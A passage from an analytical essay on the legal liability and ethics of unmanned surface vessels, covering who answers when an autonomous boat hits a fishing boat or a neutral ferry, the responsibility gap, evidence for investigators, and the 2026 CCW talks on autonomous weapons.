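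Retrained software fits this defence poorly. The Navy probably specified a result, such as detecting a six-metre boat at 500 metres, and left the training to the company. If the new version misses wooden hulls, it does not meet the specification, and the Navy never chose the feature that failed. The company has a stronger case if the Navy supplied the training pictures or insisted on a camera too weak for the job. The defence fails if the company's own tests revealed the problem and it did not tell the Navy.

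### Claims between states

The fishermen might prefer to sue at home, but immunity stops a foreign court from hearing the case or seizing the boat. Article 95 of UNCLOS, reproduced in IMOA's *Section 1. General Provisions*, gives warships on the high seas "complete immunity" from every state except their own. As a state craft, the USV is immune too, whether or not it counts as a warship. The US government may still owe compensation.

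The fishermen's government can claim that compensation. Under the general law of state responsibility, it must show that the conduct is attributable to the United States and breached an international obligation. A navy's conduct counts as the state's even when its members exceed their orders, so the claimant need not identify a guilty officer. If the collision had happened in the territorial sea, Article 31 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982) would also have made the flag state responsible for any loss its vessel caused the coastal state by breaking the rules.

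A dispute between Italy and India followed this route. In February 2012, two Italian marines guarding an oil tanker about 20.5 nautical miles off India allegedly shot and killed two fishermen on the boat *St. Antony*. Mondaq's *An UNCLOS Annex VII Tribunal Upheld the Immunity of the Italian Marines* reports that in 2020 an arbitral tribunal barred India from prosecuting the marines but held Italy responsible. According to SCC Online, Italy owed compensation for the deaths, physical harm, damage to the boat and the crew's suffering. It paid 100 million rupees more than nine years after the shooting. The marines' immunity did not prevent payment, but the families depended on the Indian government to pursue the claim.

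### A neutral ferry in wartime

In the second case, a commander authorises an armed USV to attack any enemy landing ship inside a marked part of a busy strait during the next two hours. Jamming cuts the link, and the boat then operates fully autonomously. Its software mistakes a neutral country's ferry, which has a similar bow ramp, for a landing ship. The explosion kills 30 passengers.

| Who | What somebody must prove | Main defence | What the victims can recover |
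|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | She knew the target was a ferry and could have stopped the attack | She had no link | Nothing from her personally |
| Commander | He meant to hit civilians, or knew it would happen | He made an honest mistake | Nothing from him personally |
| Approving officials | They knowingly helped somebody commit a war crime | They approved the boat for other conditions | Nothing from them personally |
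| Manufacturer | The software was defective, and the defect was not the Navy's own choice | It owes no duty of care to people whom the Navy attacks in combat | Probably nothing |
| State | It broke the law of naval warfare, for example by neglecting feasible precautions | The mistake was reasonable | Compensation through the ferry's government, or a voluntary payment |

### Is it a war crime?

Intentionally attacking civilians or civilian objects is a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires that a person mean to cause the result or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A commander who honestly believed the boat would hit only landing ships lacked that intent. The United States has not joined the ICC, but the court could have jurisdiction if the ferry was registered in a member state.

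Knowledge is harder to judge when the software has a known error rate. Suppose a test report told the commander that the software mistakes 5% of ferries for landing ships, and he knew that 20 ferries would cross the area. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. ICC judges have generally required something close to certainty, so the commander might still be acquitted there. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, and by that standard he would be in serious trouble. His knowledge would also make it much easier to prove that the state had failed to take precautions, which does not require criminal intent.

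**Command responsibility** makes a military commander criminally liable for crimes by his subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It does not fit the ferry case well because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and software can't commit one. If the supervisor made no criminal choice either, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish, and prosecutors would have to rely on the commander's own order. The doctrine would apply if the supervisor had recognised the ferry before the link failed and let the attack go on, and the commander had learned of this and done nothing.

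If the software had already hit one ferry and the commander sent it out again unchanged, he could hardly claim to be surprised when it hit another.

### Can the passengers' families sue?

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Some of the families sued the United States for negligence and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system for faulty design. The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

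The court read another exception into the Public Vessels Act, for combat in "time of war". It held that the exception applies even without a declaration of war, and whether the military acted carefully or carelessly. The judges reasoned that fear of lawsuits should not slow people in battle, and that it would make little sense to compensate a few victims of negligence when war harms so many others. The manufacturers were not liable because nobody in combat owes a duty of care to the people against whom the military directs force.

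The ferry passengers have a slightly better argument than the airliner's passengers did, because the court noted that the plane had taken off from a joint civilian and military airport and had not communicated its civilian status. A ferry broadcasting on AIS had done all it could to identify itself. But the court's main reasoning does not allow for that distinction, so the claim against the government would almost certainly fail.

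A lawsuit might fail even without a war. In 2011 a US frigate on a NATO counter-piracy mission fired on a hijacked Taiwanese fishing vessel and killed its master, Wu Lai-Yu, whom pirates were holding hostage. The Fourth Circuit rejected his widow's suit because a trial would have required judges to review the choice of ammunition, the range and the warnings. In the airliner case, the Ninth Circuit had thought courts competent to hear such claims, but the families got nothing from either court. The government paid Wu's family outside court, and it paid the airliner victims' families without admitting wrongdoing.

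The manufacturer's protection from lawsuits became less certain in April 2026, when the Supreme Court allowed a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at a US base in Afghanistan to pursue a negligence suit against Fluor, the contractor that had employed the bomber. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that contractors now have this protection only when their conduct can count as the government's own. A company whose software met the Navy's specification is probably still protected. A company that ignored its instructions, for instance by leaving ferries out of the training images when the contract required them, has lost some of that protection. But a weapon maker can still argue that it owed the ferry's passengers no duty of care, whereas Fluor had a contract to supervise workers on the soldier's base.

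Courts elsewhere offer little more. During the 1982 Falklands War, Argentine aircraft bombed *Hercules*, a neutral oil tanker, in international waters, and its owners had to scuttle it off Brazil. They first sought relief in Argentina without success (Vázquez, *Argentine Republic v. Amerada Hess Shipping Corp*, 2017). They then sued in the United States, but the Supreme Court held in *Argentine Republic v. Amerada Hess Shipping Corp* (1989) that Argentina was immune, even if the attack had broken international law. In 2012 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) confirmed that states generally have such immunity for what their armed forces do in an armed conflict, including on the territory of the state hearing the case.

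The remaining option is for the ferry's government to seek compensation. Iran took the airliner case to the ICJ, and in 1996 the United States settled by agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. In 1967, during a war in which the United States was neutral, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS *Liberty* and killed 34 people. Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one, and had paid nearly $13 million by the end of 1980. Both payments followed years of diplomacy between governments that had other reasons to settle, and a small state with little influence might get nothing.

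### The responsibility gap

In both cases, most of the people involved can point to software that did something they did not expect. Some philosophers think this leaves nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias set out the problem for machines that learn in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, their reasoning runs as follows:

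1. We can fairly blame a person for harm only if she could foresee it and had some control over its cause.
2. Makers and users cannot foresee or control everything that a learning or autonomous machine will do.
3. So when such a machine causes harm in an unforeseeable way, we cannot fairly blame its makers or users.
4. We cannot blame the machine either, because it cannot suffer punishment.
5. So nobody is responsible for the harm.
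6. A just war requires that somebody can fairly answer for each death.
7. So it is wrong to use such machines to kill.

Matthias argued that the responsibility gap exists and thought society would have to give up such machines or accept it. Sparrow added the last two steps. He considered whether the commander could accept responsibility, as with artillery shells that sometimes go astray. He argued that this becomes less fair the more the machine chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then determine less of what it does.

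The argument does not apply when a person steers the boat remotely and chooses the target, as in attacks where operators guided the boats by video.

One reply is that fielding an unpredictable machine is itself blameworthy. Any engineer knows that retraining can make software miss things it used to detect, so the officials could foresee this kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted that the USV would hit this particular fishing boat. They could have prevented it with a proper retest. The third step therefore fails in this case, because ordinary negligence explains what went wrong. If they had retested thoroughly and the software had still failed in some new way, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but the same is true when a well-inspected steel rudder snaps.

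The reply also works in the ferry case, but less completely. The commander deserves blame for letting software select targets, without a link, in a strait full of ferries. But that is blame for recklessness, and nobody can be blamed for deciding to kill the 30 passengers, because nobody made that decision. Each party may also bear only a small share of the blame if the officials tested the software only on warships, the company never asked about ferries and the commander trusted them both. Each can truthfully say that their own mistake would have been harmless without the others'. Criminal courts need more than this, so a person can be morally at fault and still face no charge.

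The other reply is that a state can be liable without anybody being personally at fault. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes that states should pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, whether or not an individual committed a crime. Existing law comes close to this in the fishing case, since the claimants can rely on the combined failings of the Navy's staff without naming a culprit. In the ferry case, the families' worst problem is that an honest mistake may not be a breach at all. The proposed rule would help them only if states defined it to cover honest mistakes, and states have not agreed to any version of it.

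A supporter of Sparrow's argument could answer that paying with taxpayers' money punishes nobody, and that officers may take more risks if they know the state will pay. Both points are fair, but they also apply to the airliner, where people made every decision and nobody was convicted. This gap in the law existed long before software could choose a target. Autonomy widens it by removing the person whose state of mind a court could examine.

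A navy can narrow the gap in responsibility by deciding in advance who is responsible for each decision. The MASS Code does this for civilian ships by keeping one human master responsible at all times. A navy could likewise make one officer responsible for approving each software version and another for approving each attack made without a communications link, and give both the power to refuse.

### What an investigator needs

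Blame and compensation depend on finding out what happened. An investigator needs the raw **recorded sensor data**, because the software's list of tracks leaves out anything it classified as waves. Storing the data is cheap, since four cameras recording at 8 megabits a second each fill about 14 gigabytes an hour, and a one-terabyte drive holds nearly three days of footage.

Software versions matter most in the fishing case. The investigator can run the recorded pictures through both the old and the new version. If the old one detects the fishing boat at 600 metres and the new one never does, the update very probably caused the collision. If both miss it, the fault is older, and the officials who approved the update have a better defence. This test is impossible if the manufacturer has overwritten the old version.

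**Control logs** should record who or what was steering at each moment, when the link failed, which commands the operator sent, and which ones the boat received. The boat and the remote operations centre should keep separate logs with separate clocks, because false satellite signals can shift a receiver's time as well as its position. An error of 20 seconds could make it seem that the supervisor ignored an alarm she had not yet received.

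The record of human orders is most important in the ferry case, because without it nobody can tell an honest mistake from a reckless one. The record should include the area, the time limit, the permitted targets, the test results the commander had seen and the name of whoever approved the attack.

The investigator must be independent of the people who approved, bought and operated the boat, and must be able to demand data from the manufacturer. Even for civilian ships, IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* lists who provides safety evidence and who accepts it among the matters still to be worked out.

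The *Vincennes* investigators could check the crew's account only because the ship had recorded its own data. Members of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the recordings showed that it was climbing.

### Why the evidence often disappears

A one-way attack USV destroys its recorder along with itself. Large merchant ships carry a recorder in a capsule that floats free if they sink, and a navy could fit a small one to an attack boat, but the enemy might pick it up. The boat can instead send a log while its link works. A list of 200 tracks at 50 bytes each, sent once a second, needs only 80 kilobits a second. In the ferry case the link had failed, so the log would be missing the most important minutes, but the navy would still have the order, the software version and everything the boat sent before the jamming.

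Even when the data survives, a navy may want to keep it secret, because sensor recordings could show an enemy how far away a boat can detect a target. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. In the resulting *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ accepted indirect evidence against Albania, because a state with exclusive control over a place may also control the evidence of what happened there. But when Britain withheld some of its own naval orders as secret, the court did not hold the refusal against it. Victims can therefore ask judges to draw inferences from indirect evidence, but cannot count on them to treat a navy's refusal to release records as evidence against it.

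A state can prevent an investigation by denying that it carried out an attack. Russia denies attacking *Contship Jet*, so it has no orders or logs to offer. The families of people killed in a similar attack would first have to prove whose boat it was.

### What navies publish

Article 94 of UNCLOS requires the flag state to hold an inquiry when its ship causes the death of another country's nationals on the high seas. If the other country holds its own inquiry, the two states must cooperate in it, but the article does not require the flag state to publish its findings.

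The US Navy has sometimes published detailed findings. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is public, and the military completed it within seven weeks of the shootdown. But the military was investigating itself, and it found no culpable conduct aboard *Vincennes*. The government later acknowledged in ICJ filings that the ship had been in Iranian waters at the time. After the 2017 destroyer collisions, the Navy published its own findings within five months, and the NTSB followed with independent reports. The Navy keeps its separate safety investigations confidential so that witnesses will speak freely, which helps prevent further accidents but denies victims some of the best evidence. Much of what outsiders know about the 2025 test accidents came from a book and anonymous sources.

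Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), a civilian body, can investigate accidents between naval and civilian vessels. In April 2015 a submerged submarine snagged the nets of the trawler *Karen* in the Irish Sea and dragged it backwards. The Royal Navy denied for months that the submarine was British, then admitted in September that it was. The MAIB reported in 2016 that the submarine's crew had mistaken the trawler for a merchant ship.

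Norway was faster. After the frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with a tanker in November 2018, civilian and military investigators worked together and published preliminary findings three weeks later. They reported that the frigate's crew had thought the tanker's lights belonged to a stationary object. Of the three countries' approaches, Norway's would suit a USV accident best, because other navies running the same software need to know about a fault within weeks. This approach would be much harder to follow in a war, when the USV is a weapon and the enemy can also read the findings.

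## Whether a deployment is ethically acceptable

A navy can obey every rule and pay for every boat it sinks, yet still wrong the people who share the water with its USVs. Sparrow and Lucas, two philosophers of military ethics, point out that the law leaves some moral questions open and permits some acts that are wrong. They also think war at sea has its own moral customs. The sea is dangerous to everyone on it, so sailors have long expected help even from enemies. During a war, merchant ships and ferries still share the water with warships because countries depend on the trade.

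### Vessel or weapon?

Lawyers ask whether an armed USV is a vessel or a weapon to find out which rules apply. For Sparrow and Lucas, the answer also affects what an autonomous boat must be able to do. The captain of a warship has to notice when an enemy crew has surrendered or when their ship is too badly damaged to fight. If an autonomous boat is a vessel, its software needs the same ability. If it is a weapon, the moral duty falls on the officer who launches it, who can act only on what he knows at the time. They compare this to a torpedo that hits a ship whose crew surrendered after the launch, where the deaths are a tragedy but the officer has committed no crime.

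Classifying an autonomous boat as a weapon is convenient for a navy. Sparrow and Lucas leave the classification open, but they doubt that it still excuses the officer when days pass between launch and attack. The time since a person last looked at the target is a better guide to whether a deployment is acceptable. That time could exceed a day, since a Corsair needs about 29 hours to cover its 1,000-mile range even at top speed. The longer it is, the more of a captain's abilities the software needs. If an operator steers the boat by video until impact, the software needs few of those abilities, because the operator can recognise a surrender.

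### Reasons to send a boat without a crew

In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that it is wrong to order people to take deadly risks for no good purpose. By that principle, a navy that can search for mines without a crew needs a reason to send people. One possible reason is that a crew protects others by keeping a lookout and pulling survivors from the water. A navy can address this concern by actually keeping a crewed ship within reach.

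Without a crew aboard, an operator can also take more time to identify an approaching boat, because waiting risks only the vessel. Sparrow and Lucas argue that the duty to take all feasible precautions may therefore demand more of an uncrewed vessel than of a crewed one, such as using sensors that reveal its position or waiting for a person to approve the attack.

Suppose that waiting before firing on an unidentified boat adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing a $1.2 million unmanned vessel. That added risk costs the navy $120,000 on average. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that value, if the unidentified boat has two fishermen aboard, waiting is worth the cost once it lowers the chance of killing them by about half a percentage point.

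Sparrow and Lucas themselves raise the main objection, which is that other forces may depend on the USV, so losing it could lead to deaths later. This may be true when the USV is screening a tanker, but it seldom is on routine patrol. A commander who relies on the objection should be able to say who would be in danger.

USVs can also give weaker states a defence, and a country under attack that cannot afford frigates has a strong claim to a cheaper weapon. Ukraine had almost no navy left, but its explosive USVs helped push Russian warships away from its coast, and grain ships could sail from Odesa again. Ukraine and the Houthis, who are not a state, ran the first long campaigns with such boats, although Sparrow and Lucas had noted in 2016 that many commentators expected industrialised nations, at least, to fight increasingly with remotely piloted and autonomous weapons.

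The Houthis used boats similar to Ukraine's to sink merchant ships, so being the weaker side cannot justify an attack. An attack must be in self-defence and aimed at a legitimate target. Ukraine's success with boats steered by video is better evidence for remote operation than for full autonomy. The hardest case for critics of autonomous weapons to answer is jamming so heavy that no control link survives, which might force a weak state to choose between letting software select targets and having no defence at sea.

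### Moving the danger from sailors to fishermen

Suppose a crewed boat patrols a fishing ground all year. On average, one of its sailors dies every 50 years, and the boat kills a fisherman in a collision every 200 years. A USV on the same patrol is worse at detecting small boats and kills a fisherman every 67 years.

| Expected deaths in 1,000 years | Sailors | Fishermen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
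| Crewed boat | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| USV at normal speed | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| USV at half speed (assumed as safe for fishermen as the crewed boat) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If only the total risk matters, the USV is better even at normal speed. It also reduces the largest risk that any one person faces. If 12 sailors take turns crewing the boat, each has a 1 in 600 chance of dying on patrol in a given year. If 400 fishermen work in the area, replacing the crewed boat with the USV raises each one's annual risk of being killed by the patrol from 1 in 80,000 to about 1 in 27,000. Fishing is already among the most dangerous jobs in the world, and the USV adds little to that danger.

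The sailors volunteered, and the navy trains, pays and insures them. The fishermen did not agree to the patrol and may gain nothing from it. They accept the dangers of fishing because it feeds their families, but that does not entitle a navy to add another for its own purposes.

The last row of the table makes the case for transferring risk much weaker. Once the crew is ashore, the sailors are safe whatever the USV's speed. Running it fast saves only time or the cost of a second boat, and it puts fishermen at greater risk. Protecting sailors conflicts with protecting fishermen only when a USV cannot do the job safely and the navy would otherwise have to send a crew.

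In peacetime such conflicts should be rare, because the navy can slow down, go elsewhere, use an aerial drone or cancel the patrol. The USV should then add almost no danger compared with the crewed patrol it replaces. People accept some danger from delivery vans without being asked, but most of them also receive deliveries. A small increase in danger from the USV is likewise easier to defend if the patrol protects the fishermen from pirates or helps them when an engine fails, particularly if their port association has agreed to it.

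War can justify more risk to civilians than peacetime does. If the enemy has mined a strait, someone has to clear it, and a crew sent to do so may die. Using a USV instead may be fair to fishermen it slightly endangers if it reopens their own route to harbour. The navy still owes them warnings, and payment for the days they stay in port. Fishermen from a neutral country have less to gain and no part in the war, so they should be exposed to less danger. On a quiet stretch of coast a hundred miles from the fighting, the peacetime limit makes sense even during a war.

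Philosophers have long disagreed about how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer praised the Free French airmen who bombed targets in occupied France from low altitude to kill fewer civilians, even though this made them easier for gunners to hit. In 2005 the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argued that a state fighting terrorists need not endanger its soldiers to protect civilians living near the terrorists in places outside its control. Walzer and Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 that an army should take as much care as if those civilians were its own citizens.

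The dispute between Kasher and Yadlin and Walzer and Margalit is about soldiers' lives. A USV has nobody aboard, so even Kasher and Yadlin's principle gives a navy no reason to protect the boat by endangering a fisherman. Walzer and Margalit's reply also provides a useful test for USVs, which is whether the navy would run the same boat, at the same speed and with the same software, through its own country's fishing fleet.

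### Does it make force easier to start?

Leaders may use force more readily when none of their own sailors can die. Sparrow and Lucas note that in peacetime, a coastal state also has more reason to distrust an uncrewed vessel than a crewed one, because its owner risks little by sending it somewhere provocative.

The evidence on escalation is mixed. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large uncrewed American aircraft near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the 150 deaths he had been told to expect were out of proportion to the loss of a drone. In war games that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran with national security professionals, players also retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. Uncrewed craft may therefore make a first move more tempting and the response to it milder. Both examples involve remotely operated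 aircraft, so they provide little evidence about the response when an uncrewed boat kills somebody.

The attack on Bandar Abbas does not settle the matter either, because the United States used Corsairs there as part of wider strikes in an existing war. A government can reduce the temptation by requiring the same political approval for an uncrewed mission as for a crewed one.

### Fear and freedom of navigation

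Merchant crews may avoid a strait if they believe armed autonomous vessels are choosing targets there, even when a mistaken attack is very unlikely. Sparrow and Lucas call this a "chilling" effect. They compare it to the fear of drifting mines, which the law restricts even though any one ship is unlikely to hit one.

Sparrow and Lucas also consider a counterexample, CAPTOR, an American weapon that entered service in 1979. It is moored in deep water and releases a torpedo when it detects an enemy submarine. It has caused little international protest, even though no person approves the launch. But CAPTOR stays in one place, threatens only submarines, and had killed no civilians when Sparrow and Lucas wrote. They expect opinion to change sharply the first time an autonomous weapon hits a passenger ship.

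Freedom of navigation is worth little if ships stay in port, so a navy may have reason to give up a useful weapon even if other people misjudge its risk. In early 2024, trade through the Suez Canal fell to about half its level of a year earlier, although the Houthis had hit only a small share of the ships in the Red Sea. This shows how shipowners react to a modest danger, but it can't be used to estimate the danger from autonomous boats, because the attacks were deliberate and most involved missiles or aerial drones.

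A navy could reassure crews by announcing where its armed boats operate and promising that a person approves every attack, but the announcement would also help the enemy. Sparrow and Lucas suspect that states will eventually tolerate armed autonomous vessels, as they came to tolerate submarines.

### Leaving the killing to a machine

Some people would object even to software that never hit the wrong ship. The ICRC (2022) argues that autonomous weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. In August 2026, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" (*UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

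Defenders answer that a sailor is no worse off for being killed by a program than by a person, and that more accurate software would spare civilians. Sparrow doubts that software will soon be able to weigh military gain against deaths, while Lucas thinks it may eventually do so better than people.

In 2020 Michael Skerker, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins offered a reason why it might matter whether a person or a machine does the killing. They argue that people who join armed forces give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other people, who can understand the value of a life, and that a commander cannot pass that permission on to a machine. One difficulty is that no sailor ever signed such an agreement, and sailors have faced mines, which cannot understand the value of a life, for well over a century. A defender of the argument could reply that mines were always a moral compromise.

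The argument protects enemy sailors. Fishermen have given up no rights, so the attacker's error rate matters more to them. The argument does not apply when a person chooses the target and software only steers. If software chooses the target, a separate worry is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

### What states have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and adopted them on 4 September 2026.

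The chair summarized the elements at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe the weapons, affirm existing law, and call for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations.

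Support for going further has grown. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 states were ready to negotiate from the CCW expert group's draft in September 2025, and more than 70 were ready a year later. By November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, but that figure includes states that are only open to negotiating them.

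The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. The experts will instead work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

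### What the draft would mean at sea

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that delegates later changed, gives the clearest idea of how such rules might affect USVs. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening in those tasks. This definition excludes an unarmed surveillance boat and probably a boat that an operator sends to a particular pier, even if it steers itself there. It includes a boat with orders to attack any enemy landing ship in a strait, because setting the type of target in advance does not exempt it. The word "can" may also extend the definition to a boat whose target-selection software is switched off.

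Under this draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and keep each weapon inside a defined perimeter. They should also be able to deactivate it in time, or give it a way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A boat that exploded on a timer in port, as may have happened at Constanța, could meet this last requirement, so naval rules would need to favour disabling the charge over detonating it.

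The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes stricter limits. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow the rest to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as warships. A warship's status, unlike a freighter's, rarely changes before the weapon arrives. Under this rule, software could select *Merkury*, but a person would have to select a cargo ship carrying arms. The ICRC says earlier drafts contained this restriction but the July 2026 version dropped it.

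In a separate paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposes confining autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. That would rule out almost all autonomous target selection in the Dover Strait or off Hormuz. Russia told the September meeting that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, and it sees no convincing case for new restrictions. A navy that expects jamming may share that view. But the restriction to warships would still let it attack the targets it most needs to hit, so that rule seems only a modest military disadvantage. Keeping autonomous weapons away from all civilian traffic would be a far greater disadvantage, but it would also protect fishermen the most.

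### Judging three deployments

The table is based on three assumed deployments. The surveillance boat sails in peacetime under supervised autonomy. On the armed patrol, software steers and a person approves each attack. The harbour case takes place during a war, and a person has chosen one fixed target, though software may steer the final stretch.

| Deployment | Acceptable if | Ruled out if |
|---|---|---|
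| Unarmed surveillance in a fishing ground | Local trials show no more danger to fishermen than from a crewed patrol. The boat is easy to see and hear. Fishermen know where it operates and whom to call about a torn net. | It misses the wooden boats people use there. It sails dark without a specific need. A shore camera would do the job. |
| Armed patrol in a strait | The weapon locks when the link fails. Orders prefer losing the boat to firing in doubt. A crewed ship can reach survivors. | Software chooses targets in mixed traffic. One supervisor has more boats than she can watch in the busiest hour. |
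| One-way attack in a commercial harbour | The target is clearly military. Planners have counted dockers and passengers, and found no less harmful way to achieve the same result. A person can abort until shortly before impact. | A ferry could reach the target after the last human check. A stray boat would stay armed. The port is neutral and the strict conditions for attacking there are not met. |

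The surveillance boat is the easiest to approve, and most of its conditions are easy to meet. People can disagree about whether fishermen should have a veto. A navy may think consultation is enough, since no coastal community can veto a crewed patrol. The fishermen may answer that a crewed patrol does not film them all day. The footage could reveal where they find fish, so the navy should at least delete any it does not need.

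An armed patrol needs a stronger reason than an unarmed one, such as recent attacks on shipping. Without such a reason, an unarmed boat can watch and call for help. Reasonable people differ over whether software may fire without approval at an incoming boat that is also uncrewed. Firing would kill nobody aboard the target and might save a tanker's crew. But the software must first reliably determine that the boat is empty, and the Houthis appear to have put dummies on their uncrewed boats. Sparrow and Lucas mention limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are already firing. They think this would greatly reduce a weapon's usefulness, but the reduction would be smaller on a patrol meant to protect shipping than on one meant to hunt warships. A weapon limited in this way would not stop an explosive boat, because such a boat never fires.

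Planners should presume that using an unmanned vessel to attack a warship in harbour is unacceptable. If they could hit the same ship at sea the next day, they should normally wait, because the blast would then not reach dockers and ferry passengers. If the ship is about to launch missiles at a city, however, waiting may kill more people than attacking. Some people would then accept a few likely deaths on the quay. Others would accept them only if the navy would launch the same attack in one of its own ports, and a planner who cannot honestly say that it would should not send the vessel.
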